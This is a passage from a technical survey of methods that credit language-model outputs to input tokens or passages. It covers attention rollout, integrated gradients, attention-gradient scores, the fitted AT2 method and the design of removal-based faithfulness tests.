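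Rollout also does not depend on which answer one wants to explain. For the story about John, it would give each token the same credit whether the answer was "excited" or "nervous".

Attention sinks also distort rollout in language models. Suppose every ordinary token puts 0.7 of its attention on the first token in every layer. Rollout averages each attention matrix with the identity matrix, so each layer moves 35% of the remaining credit to the first token, which keeps it because it can attend only to itself. After 20 layers, the other tokens retain $0.65^{20}$ of the credit, or about 0.02%. Rollout would credit almost everything to the sink, even if the sink's value vectors added almost nothing.

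Attention flow, proposed in the same paper as rollout, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes how much could flow from each input token to the output. With the same mixed weights, A gets 0.40 and B gets 0.45, because the narrowest section of each route limits its flow. Computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so the method is too slow for most language-model prompts.

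Rollout was designed for encoders that classify text, and it did poorly when *AtMan* (2023) applied it to models that generate text. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, rollout reached an average precision of 23.1 and a recall of 53.4. The AtMan method, which changes attention to input tokens and measures the effect on the output, reached 73.7 and 93.4. On pictures, rollout gave large spurious scores to the last two patches. These results come from the paper that introduced the competing method, and they measure agreement with labelled answers and objects, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness.

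## Crediting an answer to its sources: scores checked against removal

When a language model answers a question about a long document, users may want to know which passage the answer depends on. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give the example of a football report that mentions three field goals by Neil Rackers, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, correctly answered that his shortest was 21 yards, then listed all three distances. But when the researchers averaged the model's attention over all heads and layers, a seemingly arbitrary token scored highest.

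An answer can rest on a passage in two senses. The passage influences the answer if removing it makes the answer less probable. It supports the answer if the answer follows from it, whether or not it influenced the answer. Attribution scores are usually meant to measure influence, but a reader who checks a citation is checking for support.

Measuring influence by removing one passage at a time takes one model run per passage for every answer, so researchers try to predict the effect of removal with scores that take less compute.

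### Gradients and saturation

One simple score for a passage is the size of the gradient over its tokens. *ContextCite* (2024) and *AttriBoT* (2024), which both introduce removal-based methods, use this score as a baseline. Gradient times input instead takes the dot product of each token's gradient with its input vector. This estimates the effect of setting the vector to zero, assuming that the output changes at a constant rate as the vector shrinks.

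Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how that assumption can fail. Take the function

$$f(x) = 1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$, both the gradient and gradient times input are zero, yet setting $x$ to zero would change the output from 1 to 0.

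Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in the output. In general, the scores from integrated gradients add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output for the baseline.

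This leaves open how to divide the credit between passages. In the table, $x_1$ and $x_2$ stand for two passages, and removing a passage sets its value to zero. The last column gives the coefficients of a linear function fitted to the outputs when each passage is removed with probability 1/2.

| Case | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Removing one passage | Fit to random removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
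| One passage: $f(x)$ at $x=2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Same fact in two passages: $f(x_1+x_2)$ at (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| Both passages needed: $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

The random-removal fit credits both copies of a repeated fact, but it gives the same scores whether either passage is enough or both are needed. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the case where both inputs are needed and call the choice between giving all the credit to one input, $x_1$, and splitting it equally "somewhat subjective".

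They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that others found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and proves uniqueness under different conditions. None of these conditions determines which kind of removal a user cares about.

Integrated gradients also requires more computation. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that it takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives, which describe how the gradient itself changes. Its full version took 1,230 seconds for 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens. Second derivatives alone would not help with the example above, because they are also zero where the function is flat.

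### Attention times its gradient

Another common score multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, use it to study why vision-language models describe objects that are not in the picture. For each layer, they add up the products over the heads $h$ and drop the sign:

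$$I_{ij} = \left|\sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial \alpha^h_{ij}}\right|$$

They call $I_{ij}$ the information flow from token $j$ to token $i$. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, had used the same formula and given its origin, a Taylor expansion. If an attention weight shrinks by a small fraction $\varepsilon$, the loss changes by about

$$-\varepsilon\,\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\alpha_{ij}}$$

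The product is therefore a first-order estimate of the effect of a small change in the weight. Using it to predict the effect of removing the weight means extrapolating linearly from $\varepsilon=0$ to $\varepsilon=1$.

The score does improve on raw attention in one respect. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to a head's output at position $i$. Since that output is a weighted sum of the projected values $\tilde v_j$,

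$$\alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\alpha_{ij}} = g_i\cdot(\alpha_{ij}\tilde v_j)$$

Like the contribution score, the product takes the value vector into account, but it measures the weighted value along the direction that changes the loss rather than along the head's own output.

The score can still be zero for a connection that carries the whole answer. Suppose the loss is $\text{ReLU}(1-4\alpha)$ and the connection's weight $\alpha$ is 0.5. The loss and its gradient are both zero, so the score is zero, but blocking the connection would raise the loss to 1. Conversely, a fixed marker at the start of a text can get a high score even though it holds no information about the text.

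The formula also treats each weight as if it could change alone, but blocking one connection raises the other weights. It sums over the heads before taking the absolute value, so heads with opposite effects can cancel out.

Wang and colleagues studied prompts that contain solved examples, such as film reviews followed by the label "Positive" or "Negative". In GPT2-XL, the scores suggested that information moves from the examples to the labels in early layers, and from the labels to the final position in later layers. The researchers tested this interpretation with attention knockout.

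Stopping the labels from attending to the preceding text in the first five layers changed the model's predictions substantially. Blocking this attention in the last five layers, or isolating random non-label words instead, had little effect. The saliency scores helped the researchers decide what to test, but the evidence that the labels collect information the model uses comes from blocking the attention.

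Tang and colleagues did not test the score in a comparable way. In 500 pictures, they found low scores for image tokens and high scores for the system prompt, the standing instructions before the user's question. Their method, VisFlow, changes the attention to selected tokens and in selected heads. It raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 score on POPE, the object-presence benchmark, from 81.5 to 89.6 in the easiest setting and from 73.5 to 84.4 in the hardest.

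However, VisFlow selects tokens and heads by attention alone, so this improvement does not validate the information-flow score. Its settings for POPE also multiply attention to both "salient" image tokens and attention sinks by 20, although the method is described as weakening the sinks. The gain on POPE therefore cannot be credited to moving attention away from the sinks.

*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) also treats the product as a sign of information. In one task, the scores rose from the first solved example to the last, which the paper takes as a hint that later examples provide more information. The scores could also rise this way if the model tends to attend to nearby text.

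A first-order estimate can still be useful for choosing what to test. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) compares gradients on attention heads with the measured change in accuracy after modifying those heads. How well the gradients ranked the heads depended on the loss. With the recommended loss, the relevant heads were in the top 1% of the ranking in the scenarios where this was examined, so researchers would need to test far fewer heads directly.

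### Fitting attention to the effects of removal

Cohen-Wang and colleagues make the strongest case for attention as a basis for attribution. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, fitted so that the resulting scores predict what happens when parts of the prompt are removed. The score of source $s$, which may be a token, a sentence or a passage, is

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(s)$$

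Here $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to all the tokens of $s$, averaged over the generated tokens under study.

To find the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues had the model answer 2,000 training prompts. For each prompt, they selected tokens at random 32 times, keeping each token with probability ½, and blocked attention to the rest in every layer and head. Each time, they recorded the probability the model assigned to a sentence from its original answer.

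The prediction for each selection is the sum of the scores of the tokens that remain. The coefficients start out equal for all heads, and training adjusts them until these sums correlate as closely as possible with the log-odds of the recorded probabilities. Because correlation does not depend on scale, the scores predict which removals will lower the probability more, but not how far it will fall.

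Suppose one head puts 0.60 of its attention on the passage with the answer and 0.10 on the opening passage, while another puts 0.05 on the answer passage and 0.90 on the opening one. Averaging the heads gives the answer passage 0.325 and the opening passage 0.50. If the heads are instead weighted by coefficients of 1 and 0.1 and summed, the answer passage scores higher, with 0.605 against 0.19.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with averaged attention, gradient size and the method from *ContextCite*. The *ContextCite* method fits a new linear function for every answer, using 32 to 256 removals. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on summaries and questions about documents. They also tested a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, crediting its final answers to its intermediate thoughts.

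Two measures check the scores against the effects of removing sources. The first is the drop in the answer's log-probability when the five highest-scoring sources are removed. The second, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing random sets of sources.

AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients on these measures. It did about as well as fitting a new function with many removals, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. Coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients trained on single tokens also worked for sentences.

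| Method | Cost before use | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | None | Little more than reading out the weights |
| Gradient size | None | At least one backward pass |
| New fit for every answer | None | At least 32 forward passes for similar quality |
| AT2 | About 64,000 forward passes | Less than half the time of one forward pass |

The time for AT2 includes recomputing the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention do not store. After about 2,000 answers, AT2's total time, including training, falls below that of running 32 removals per answer.

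Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the scores to choose which passages to keep for 4,000 questions from HotpotQA. Each question needs two passages, and most of the others are distractors. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages and asking again improved the answers, and AT2 helped more than averaged attention or a new fit with 32 removals. This test is useful because it measures whether the answers are correct, but the version of AT2 it used had been trained on HotpotQA.

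### Why the fitted score works

Averaging attention across heads counts every head equally, including those whose attention has little to do with the answer. AT2 can give such heads a small coefficient. Its coefficients also partly make up for what attention weights leave out. Even when a head's heat map looks sharp, its attention will not predict the effects of removal well if its value vectors are usually short or its output usually has little effect on later layers.

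Scoring whole sentences probably helps too, because the score then includes attention to a full stop where the model has gathered the sentence's content.

However, each head has the same coefficient for every prompt, so AT2 cannot correct for one token with an unusually short value vector. A high coefficient also does not prove that the model relies on that head, because the head may tend to attend to the same passages as the heads the model does rely on. AT2 turns attention into a good predictor of removal effects, but it does not establish how the model reached its answer.

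Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two further limits. The score is a sum over sources, so it misses interactions, such as two passages that are useful only together. Attention also helps produce the whole distribution over possible next words, not just the word the model writes. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model may attend to evidence for both, even though it writes only "cat".

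Written reasoning complicates the removal check. Suppose a model reads the football report, writes "the shortest was 21 yards" in its thoughts and then answers. If someone removes the report but leaves the thoughts, the answer may not change. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by scoring how much each generated token depends on all earlier tokens, then passing the credit back through the generated text to the prompt. Methods that omit the intermediate steps can credit the wrong parts of the prompt.

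### What removal tests measure

A plausible heat map is not evidence that the highlighted tokens carry the information the model uses. Abdelhalim and colleagues shuffled token embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and report that the resulting maps still looked linguistically structured.

Removal tests usually measure two properties. Comprehensiveness is high if removing the top-scoring tokens changes the output a lot. Sufficiency is high if keeping only those tokens preserves the output.

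Adding a few passages to a prompt can raise accuracy by much more than removing them from a larger set lowers it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports this for cybersecurity questions with six passages in each prompt. For Qwen3-32B, the three passages ranked highest by TracLLM, a removal-based method, raised accuracy as much as all six did. Removing those three lost only 44% of the gain, so the other passages could partly replace them.

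Trinh and colleagues also show that a passage's influence on an answer can differ from how well it supports that answer. They fine-tuned models on the source material for three of the six passages, so the models could use that content without being given the passages. Three of the four attribution methods they tested then tended to give lower scores.

If a score is meant to predict the effect of removing a passage, it should fall when the model can give the same answer without that passage. Trinh and colleagues call such low scores unfaithful because the passages still support the answer. The mistake is to read a low score as a sign that the passage is irrelevant.

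The rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed only weakly, at 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical. If each method ranked six passages, two random rankings would score about 0.33 on average. New knowledge may not be the only reason for the low agreement. Fine-tuning a model on unrelated text would be a useful comparison.

The choice of test can also favour certain methods. Trinh and colleagues note that measuring the drop after removing one passage favours methods that remove passages one at a time, and that the linear datamodeling score favours methods fitted to random removals. AT2 has the same advantage in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' evaluation, although they tested it on new examples.

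A more basic problem, as with any ablation, is that a prompt with missing words is an unusual input. Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished the effects of altering the input from a fault in the model or in the attribution method.

The problem is less serious for whole passages, because a prompt with five passages instead of six is still ordinary text. Swapping a fact, such as "21-yard" for "19-yard" in the football report, also keeps the text natural.

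### Controlling how much of the prompt remains

To make removal tests less abrupt, researchers developed versions that use the scores as probabilities. For sufficiency, the test keeps token $i$ with probability $s_i$, its attribution score, and otherwise replaces its input vector with zeros. For comprehensiveness, it keeps the token with probability $1-s_i$. If $\Delta$ is the distance between the new and original output distributions, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when all input vectors are zero, the results are

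$$\text{sufficiency}=\frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0},\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that this approach can favor an attribution method because its scores are higher on average. Such a method keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, so it can do better on both without ranking the words any better.

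On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept 80 words on average, with a sufficiency of 0.132. Integrated gradients kept 18 words, with a sufficiency of 0.089. Of the eight methods compared, only Huang and Chan's own method did better than random scores, and it kept 62 words.

In a January 2026 proposal, which they later revised, they correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a target $\pi$:

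$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

where $m$ is the number of tokens. For example, one method gives three words scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. The ranking is the same, but the first method would keep 1.8 words on average and the second only 1.26. With a target of 0.42, squaring the first set makes the two identical. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

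They also introduce their own attribution method, Grad-ELLM. It is closely related to attention times its gradient, but it uses the score for the next word instead of the loss, keeps only positive effects and replaces the softmax weights with flatter ones. It took 0.32 seconds per review with Llama, compared with 6.45 for integrated gradients and 45.2 for value zeroing, which sets tokens' value vectors to zero and measures the effect.

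The table shows averages over five datasets, where higher is better. One column leaves out BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. DeepLIFT compares a network's activations with those for a baseline input, and ReAGent replaces words with suggestions from another language model.

| Method | Llama, sufficiency | Llama, comprehensiveness | The same without BoolQ | Mistral, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness |
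|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.493 | 0.768 | 0.567 | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Gradient size | 0.500 | 0.878 | 0.543 | 0.467 | 0.490 |
| Gradient times input | 0.504 | 0.878 | 0.549 | 0.467 | 0.493 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.504 | 0.864 | 0.542 | 0.458 | 0.499 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.505 | 0.887 | 0.552 | 0.460 | 0.517 |
| Value zeroing | 0.495 | 0.766 | 0.568 | 0.463 | 0.516 |
| ReAGent | 0.459 | 0.761 | 0.476 | 0.419 | 0.502 |
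| Grad-ELLM | 0.487 | 0.919 | 0.550 | 0.454 | 0.520 |
| Random | 0.427 | 0.779 | 0.502 | 0.365 | 0.499 |

Grad-ELLM has the highest comprehensiveness for both models, but its lead on Llama comes from BoolQ. Without that dataset, value zeroing and last-layer attention rank highest on Llama, even though both do worse than random scores when BoolQ is included in the average.

With Llama on BoolQ, every method has a comprehensiveness above 1.5, and random scores reach 1.89, so blanking part of the prompt changed the output more than blanking all of it. This suggests that the test partly measures how much an odd input disrupts the model. Controlling the number of words does not solve this, because every altered prompt still has whole words replaced by zeros. Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may differ from natural text.

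The comparison's settings also favour Grad-ELLM. Huang and Chan chose the number of layers it uses that worked best for each model and dataset. They ran integrated gradients with 16 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues describe. Grad-ELLM's lead over DeepLIFT on Mistral is only 0.003.

The ranking changes again with a larger model. On Llama-3.1-70B, last-layer attention had the highest sufficiency (0.619) and nearly matched Grad-ELLM on comprehensiveness (0.416 and 0.420). Random scores had higher comprehensiveness than integrated gradients (0.377 and 0.366).

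In another version of the test, Huang and Chan kept the attention weights from the original prompt, so that removing a word could not redirect attention. On the smaller Llama model, DeepLIFT then had the highest sufficiency and value zeroing had the highest comprehensiveness. Grad-ELLM did worse than last-layer attention on both measures. Value zeroing also removes content without changing the attention weights, so this version may favour it.

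The weaker results for attention in these tests do not count against AT2, because Huang and Chan tested only raw weights from the last layer. A direct comparison would need to test AT2's fitted coefficients with a kind of removal that was not used to fit them.
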